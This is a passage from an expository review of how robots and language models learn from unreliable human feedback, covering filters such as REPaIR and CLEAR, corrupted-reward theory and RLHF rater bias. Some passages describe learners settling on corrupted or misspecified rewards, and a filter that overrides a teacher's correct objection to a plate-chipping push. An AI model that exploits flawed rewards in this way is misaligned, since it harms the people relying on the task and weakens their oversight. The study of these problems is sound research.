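However, the robot can also ignore the teacher. Kessler Faulkner and colleagues left this option out of the ten settings because at C = 0.5, p = 0 or w = 0 the algorithms reduce to Q-learning, which they compared separately. With REPaIR, policy shaping and TAMER-W outperformed Q-learning only when at least 60 percent of states had correct feedback, and TAMER-P only when at least 80 percent did. So at 40 percent, REPaIR protected the robot from a misleading teacher, but the robot still did no better than it would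 have by ignoring the teacher.

The results also depend on which values of C were tested. Half of the ten values are below 0.5, so they treat the teacher as wrong more often than right. Those settings are poorly suited to a perfect teacher and easy to beat. Without REPaIR, the best results came from matching C to the actual quality of the feedback, so a programmer who could check a sample of the teacher's labels might do better by setting C accordingly. Kessler Faulkner and colleagues claim only that REPaIR matches or improves the expected result when nobody knows the teacher's quality, and the table supports that for policy shaping.

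The two TAMER variants had little chance to recover from bad feedback. They are designed to reduce the teacher's influence over time, but in these experiments p and w fell by only 0.01 percent per episode, or about 1 percent over the run. With a faster decline, they would have performed better against REPaIR when the feedback was poor.

REPaIR also learns about every state-action pair separately. The bin task has at most 765 pairs (153 possible combinations of contents times five actions), so a robot can visit the important ones many times in 100 episodes. A teacher's blind spot usually covers a whole region, such as every position near a joint limit, but REPaIR cannot use what it learns about one position to judge feedback on the next. Kessler Faulkner and colleagues suggest extending it to share what it learns between similar states and to handle continuous states.

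### A camera in place of the teacher

In the simulations, the experimenters chose where the feedback would be wrong. They also ran a test in which errors arose naturally, using a robot arm and an object detector. The robot moved its gripper over a table divided into a 4-by-4 grid and had to reach down when the gripper was above a cup. The detector's program gave "good" feedback whenever the gripper moved closer to the cup and "bad" feedback otherwise. When the arm came between the camera and the cup, the detector could lose the cup and label a correct move "bad". The gripper completely hid the cup in 25 percent of states and partly hid it in another 12.5 percent.

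The reward came from a more reliable source, the gripper. If it could not close fully after reaching down, something was in it, and the robot received 100 points. The robot lost 10 points if the grasp failed or it ran out of its sixteen allowed actions.

Over 40 episodes, the area under the learning curve averaged 1788.3 for policy shaping with REPaIR. Without REPaIR, it averaged 1680.2 with C = 0.8 and 1026.7 with C = 0.2. Each average comes from only five runs, and the differences were not statistically significant (p = 0.44). REPaIR's lead over C = 0.8 was about 6 percent, and this is the fairer comparison because C = 0.2 makes policy shaping treat the detector as wrong four times out of five. The test shows that the filter can run on a real robot with a flawed sensor, but it is too small to show that the filter helps.

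For this test, Kessler Faulkner and colleagues set policy shaping's thresholds to 0 and 0.95, compared with 0.05 and 0.35 in the bin task. They point out that the thresholds depend on the task and the algorithm and need no adjustment for the quality of the feedback. That is an advantage if one robot will have many teachers. But the same algorithm needed very different thresholds for two small tasks, and they do not explain how a programmer should find suitable thresholds for a new task.

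### Judging feedback from the learning curve

Neither of these tests involved a human teacher. *Using Learning Curve Predictions to Learn from Incorrect Feedback* (Kessler Faulkner and Thomaz, 2023) includes a human study of a second filter, CLEAR (Classification for Learning Erroneous Assessments using Rewards). Like the first filter, CLEAR needs a reward from the environment but no prior model of the teacher. It classifies feedback as correct or incorrect using the robot's learning curve, which shows how the reward changes during training.

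In the study, people's feedback was 57.5 percent correct before filtering and 65 percent correct afterwards. The first figure is not far above what random clicking on "good" and "bad" would achieve, which is about 50 percent if the two were equally common. The volunteers who judged Pac-Man moves had given labels good enough for policy shaping to use with C = 0.7, and REPaIR's experiments used 0.8. With either value, a robot would trust teachers like these far too much.

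An increase of 7.5 percentage points makes a large difference because feedback near 50 percent accuracy carries so little information. If errors were independent and C matched the true accuracy, policy shaping would need a balance of 8 to reach 90 percent confidence in an action at 57.5 percent accuracy, but only 4 at 65 percent. The balance would also build up twice as fast at 65 percent, so the robot would need an average of about 13 comments on the same action, compared with 53 at 57.5 percent. Extra comments would not remove any remaining errors that come from a misunderstanding, however, and more than a third of the filtered feedback was still wrong.

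Kessler Faulkner and Thomaz report that CLEAR matched or outperformed reinforcement learning without human teachers in every case they tested, and was more reliable than the methods they compared it with. For a robot with an unknown teacher, learning without a teacher is a more useful baseline than a badly chosen trust setting, because the robot can always learn alone.

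## What a learner must know to detect wrong feedback

REPaIR and CLEAR both check a teacher's comments against the task's reward. Without such a check, a robot that hears "bad" whenever it turns left cannot tell whether left turns are bad or the teacher is mistaken, because it would hear the same word either way.

Kessler Faulkner and colleagues conclude that the robot needs a reliable source of information besides the feedback, because a correct teacher of one task and a mistaken teacher of another can give identical feedback. REPaIR uses a reward function written by an expert as that source and treats comments that conflict with it as probable errors. The need for outside information is well supported, but it is less clear whether that information has to be a complete and correct reward function.

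### What can be proved about unreliable rewards

Kessler Faulkner and colleagues cite a theorem proved in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017). The theorem concerns unreliable rewards rather than unreliable teachers. Each state has a true reward between 0 and 1, and a corruption function turns this into the reward the learner observes. In one of the paper's examples, a household robot's reward sensor shorts out in the shower and gives its highest reading there.

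The proof pairs every possible world with a mirror image, in which a state with true reward r has true reward 1 − r instead. The corruption function also changes, so that the learner observes the same thing in both worlds and therefore behaves the same way. If it earns an average true reward of 0.9 per step in one world, it earns 0.1 in the other, so it cannot do well in both.

Everitt and colleagues measure failure by regret, which is how much less true reward a learner earns than the best policy for its world would. If every reward function and every corruption function is possible, any learner's worst-case regret is at least half that of the worst possible learner. The robot could leave the shower and bake cakes, but it cannot rule out that the reward for cakes is the corrupt one.

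The same mirroring applies to labels, though this is an inference. If a robot must put cups in one of two boxes, a teacher who wants the left box and is always right gives the same labels as one who wants the right box and is always wrong. Policy shaping avoids the problem by setting C above 0.5, which assumes in advance that the teacher is right more often than not. That assumption is also outside information, but it isn't information about the reward.

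Limiting the amount of corruption is not always enough. Everitt and colleagues also consider worlds in which only a few states are corrupt, high rewards are common, and the learner can reach any state and stay there. They construct cases where even a learner that tries to allow for corruption settles in a state with the lowest true reward. Its long-run regret per step is 1 − 1/n, where n is the number of states that might be corrupt, so with ten such states it loses 0.9 out of a possible 1.

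The learner fails because it observes a state's reward only while it is in that state, so nothing contradicts a false reading. Everitt and colleagues show that it can succeed if it can also learn about a state from other states. Suppose at most q states give corrupt readings. The learner can find the true reward of any state that it can observe either from a state known to be safe or from more than 2q different states, which means five states when q = 2. With more than 2q readings, the majority is right because at most q are wrong.

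This would suit the camera in REPaIR's robot test. The camera lost sight of the cup only when the arm blocked it, so moving the arm gives a correct view. It wouldn't suit the teacher who doesn't know the arm's joint limits, because that teacher misjudges the same positions wherever the arm is. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that an irrational supervisor's errors probably call for different assumptions.

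### Relying on an error rate

Wei, Kessler Faulkner and Thomaz, in *Policy Shaping in Continuous State Spaces*, extend policy shaping to states described by continuous measurements such as joint angles. A robot rarely meets exactly the same state twice in such a task, so it cannot build up a feedback balance for each one. Their algorithm, Deep Policy Shaping, trains a neural network to predict whether an action is good, including in states where the teacher has never commented. If the network gives an action probability y of being good, the chance of hearing "good" is

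P("good") = yC + (1 − y)(1 − C)

Training adjusts the network to make the labels it has received as likely as possible. The programmer still has to supply C.

Wei and colleagues tested the algorithm on a simulated two-joint arm reaching for a target. They flipped a simulated teacher's labels at random and set C to the teacher's true accuracy. The table shows the change in total reward compared with the same learner without a teacher. The comparison method, DQN-TAMER, combines TAMER with that learner. Each cell gives the average over 100 random choices of the algorithm's other settings, then the result for the best of ten choices.

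| Correct feedback | Deep Policy Shaping | DQN-TAMER |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | +16% / +35% | +5% / +25% |
| 75% | +4% / +15% | +1% / +1% |
| 60% | −2% / +6% | −6% / +11% |

At 60 percent, Deep Policy Shaping did not differ significantly from learning alone, even though it had the exact error rate. The learner can use this rate to decide how much to discount every label, but not to identify which labels are wrong. If a teacher misjudged a whole region of the arm's movement, the network would probably learn the mistake and extend it to nearby states.

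### Relying on a clean sample

In *CANDERE-COACH*, Li, Das and Taylor (2024) do not use the reward function during learning. Their program starts with a small set of correct labels, about 25 to 40 in a pole-balancing task, and trains a classifier to predict the right label for any state and action. It then ranks new comments by how well they fit the classifier's predictions. If 30 percent of comments are wrong, it keeps the 70 percent that fit best and reverses some of those that fit worst.

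With a scripted teacher, the learning method performed better with this filter than without it in three simulated tasks, at both 30 and 40 percent wrong feedback. But at 40 percent, its performance was unstable in the pole-balancing task and fell short of the success score in a lunar-landing game. Performance also began to decline when 30 percent of the starting labels were wrong.

The method depends on knowing the error rate and on errors being random. Li and colleagues found that random errors eventually average out. With unlimited feedback, the unfiltered method slowly learned to balance the pole even when 40 percent of the labels were wrong. A teacher's consistent misunderstanding is harder to detect, because a classifier can learn it as easily as it learns a correct rule. If the starting labels don't cover the situations the teacher misunderstands, the classifier has no basis for flagging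 the resulting feedback as unusual. Li and colleagues leave errors that depend on the situation to future work.

### Relying on signs of doubt

In Scherf, Turan and Koert's *Learning from Unreliable Human Action Advice in Interactive Reinforcement Learning*, the teacher recommends an action before the robot moves. The robot scores the advice in three ways and trusts it only as much as the lowest score allows:

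- Consistency measures how often the teacher has given the same advice in that state.
- Hindsight measures whether the advised action has been part of a high-reward episode, an idea taken from REPaIR.
- Behavioural cues measure how long the teacher takes to answer and how much the teacher's face moves.

Scherf and colleagues first simulated a teacher who gave wrong advice in one square of a grid. When the wrong advice varied, using consistency and hindsight helped the robot learn faster than a method that reduced its trust in advice equally everywhere over time. When the teacher recommended the same wrong move each time, consistency and hindsight gave no advantage over that method, and the robot learned more slowly than it did without advice. Adding behavioural cues solved this problem, but they had programmed the simulated teacher to appear uncertain nearly every time it was wrong.

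Real people did not always hesitate when they were wrong. Twenty-eight participants helped a robot sort coloured objects into boxes with matching colour labels, but the correct rule was to sort by weight, which only the robot could sense. When participants were not told the results, they took a median of 1.60 seconds to choose a box, often wrongly, and 1.81 seconds to give other advice, such as when to grasp. In another experiment, they knew that weight mattered but had to judge unfamiliar objects. Their median time for choosing a box rose to 2.56 seconds, compared with 1.27 for other advice.

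Response time can therefore reveal when people are unsure, but not when they are confidently wrong. In the coloured-object experiments, consistency and hindsight still helped the robot learn faster than it did without advice. Hindsight probably accounted for much of this improvement, because the reward showed the robot which box was right.

### When the teacher is right and the reward is incomplete

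If the reward omits something that matters, the same check can lead the robot to treat a good teacher's feedback as wrong. This is an inference from REPaIR's published rules, since Kessler Faulkner and colleagues did not test such a case.

Suppose a robot earns 100 points for putting a plate away and loses 1 for each move, and the programmer did not think to penalise breakage. Putting the plate away gently takes ten moves and earns 90 points. A fast, rough push takes four moves and earns 96, but chips the plate. The teacher says "bad" to the rough push.

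The rough push has led to the best total so far, so REPaIR's trust in the "bad" is 0. At the thresholds used in the simulated bin task, all three versions of the filter turn that "bad" into a "good". Three objections would become three approvals, and with C = 0.8, policy shaping would then give the push a 64/65 probability of being right, compared with 1/65 without the filter.

The filter would be working as designed, because the objection counts as wrong under REPaIR's definition of correct feedback. Kessler Faulkner and colleagues expect the programmer to penalise states the robot should avoid, and a penalty for breakage would fix this example. But the programmer has to anticipate breakage, and the teacher's objection may be the first sign that the penalty is missing.

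People care about how a robot carries out a task. Hilpert, Baraka and Broekens (2026), in *Teaching is a Process*, showed 34 people videos of a cleaning robot and a robot arm at early, middle and late stages of learning, and asked them how they would help. Some wanted the robot to slow down, move more precisely or avoid damaging furniture. Hilpert and colleagues classify some of these aims as separate from completing the task. The participants couldn't intervene, so the study shows what people say they would teach, not what they would do during a lesson.

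Baraka and colleagues say that distinguishing poor teaching from an imperfect model of what the user wants is an open problem. They also ask what kinds of ground truth a robot might have, such as an expert's reward function or a defined goal state. They argue that a robot needs some ground truth that a dangerous instruction cannot override for safety reasons, and suggest it could warn well-meaning users when their teaching might lead to unsafe behaviour.

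In the plate example, if a teacher keeps objecting to a move that the reward favors, the robot could similarly warn someone who can change the reward about the conflict. Even discarding the teacher's comments would be safer than reversing them.

### Accuracy compared with what?

An incomplete reward would also distort measurements of how accurate people are. For *CHARM* (2025), a study from Short's group at Tufts, Fang, Yu and colleagues asked 46 people in a university atrium to rate simulated robots assembling nuts and preparing coffee. The robots paused every 30 actions for a rating on a five-point scale from "very dissatisfied" to "very satisfied". After grouping the ratings into negative, neutral and positive, Fang and colleagues found that participants were 51.79 percent accurate on average and that the best reached 74.5 percent.

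There were three possible answers, so that average is not equivalent to a coin toss. Accuracy here means agreement with a reward function that a program derived from expert demonstrations, so a participant who disliked a jerky but successful movement could count as inaccurate.

People with more experience of robots agreed with the reward somewhat more often (a correlation of 0.25), as did those with more education or a technical background (0.16). Fang and colleagues then trained a model to predict whether a rating would be positive or negative. The model was right 79.35 percent of the time using the reward alone, and 87.03 percent when it also used questionnaire answers about the person's background, personality and teaching style.

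This suggests that a single value of C will not suit every teacher. But Fang and colleagues split the ratings at random, so the same person's ratings could appear in both the training and the test data. The questionnaire answers may have helped the model recognise individuals. If so, it would predict a new person's ratings less well.

### When people's judgements become the reward

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers use people's judgements to build the reward itself. For a language model, people typically compare answers, a second model learns to predict which ones they prefer, and its predictions become the reward for further training. According to *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026), developers find this useful for intuitions that are easy to express but hard to formalise.

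REPaIR's filter needs a reward that does not depend on the feedback it is checking. This poses a difficulty for using REPaIR with language models, about which Kessler Faulkner and colleagues make no claims. If the reward comes from people's comparisons, a mistake that most of those people share will also be in the reward, and the filter will count the few correct comparisons as errors.

Disagreement between people isn't enough to identify wrong feedback, because it often isn't a sign of error. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) reports a study that found disagreement in over 30 percent of examples in two preference datasets, MultiPref and HelpSteer2. Pure annotation error accounted for fewer than a quarter of those cases. People can also disagree because, for instance, some prefer detailed answers and others prefer short ones.

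People also contradict themselves. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) examined pairs of similar prompts that the same person had rated, and counted the scores as conflicting if they differed by at least 15 points. The median annotator gave conflicting scores on more than half of these pairs in the PRISM dataset and on about a third in PluriHarms.

Developers can find some errors without outside information by looking for contradictions. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) removes examples in which the preferred answer has a lower quality grade than the rejected one, but keeps cases where people simply grade differently. This catches careless labels but not mistakes that someone makes consistently.

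Developers can correct for random errors if they know how common the errors are. Suppose 90 percent of careful judgements favor answer A, but a random 20 percent of all labels are flipped. A's share then falls to 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 74 percent. Developers who know the error rate can work back to 90 percent. Otherwise, they can't rule out that careful people are split 74 to 26. *Learning a calibrated decision head from logged bandit feedback* (2026), which studies a related problem outside RLHF, tests its methods on labels flipped at a known rate and acknowledges that the rate for real feedback is unknown.

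Random flips leave A in the lead, but a shared bias can put the wrong answer ahead. *The Polite Liar* (2025) argues, based on research from 2020, that people often choose a confident, slightly wrong answer over an accurate one that expresses doubt. If each rater had a 70 percent chance of making that mistake, a majority of three independent raters would make it 78 percent of the time, and a larger panel would make it more often. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists the same bias and recommends fact-checking, expert labels and answers grounded in retrieved documents, all of which add information from outside the original comparisons.

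*A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (2025) analyses a simplified theoretical setting in which training follows people's preferences exactly. The resulting policy chooses whatever action the labeller believes is best, even if that belief is wrong. A labeller who did not know a robot arm's joint limits would therefore train the arm to attempt paths it cannot follow.

Gaikwad (2025), in *Murphy's Laws of AI Alignment*, studies feedback that is systematically biased in some contexts. If a reliable source identifies those contexts, the learner can concentrate its questions there and bring its expected shortfall below a chosen level. Developers would still need to find such a source.

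### Outcomes that a computer can check

For some tasks, a computer can check whether an answer is right by running a program's tests or verifying a calculation. This gives developers a reference that does not depend on raters' impressions, much as the gripper in REPaIR's robot test showed whether the robot had grasped the cup.

With such a reference, developers can measure how far a learned reward is off. *SWE-RM* (2025) describes a reward model that scores attempts at software engineering tasks without running the code. If the model scores a group of attempts at 0.9 and only 60 percent succeed, it is overconfident by 0.3. The analysis shows that this error carries over into the training updates. *Rufus-Air* (2026), a recipe for training a language model, distinguishes its RLHF stage from its reasoning and coding stages because a higher reward model score in the RLHF stage does not always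 mean a better response.

But automatic checks can also be incomplete. A program may pass every test and still expose users' passwords because nobody wrote a test for that. If developers always trusted the tests over reviewers, they would dismiss a reviewer's correct objection, just as REPaIR would dismiss the complaint about the chipped plate. It would be better to investigate the objection and add the missing test if the reviewer is right.
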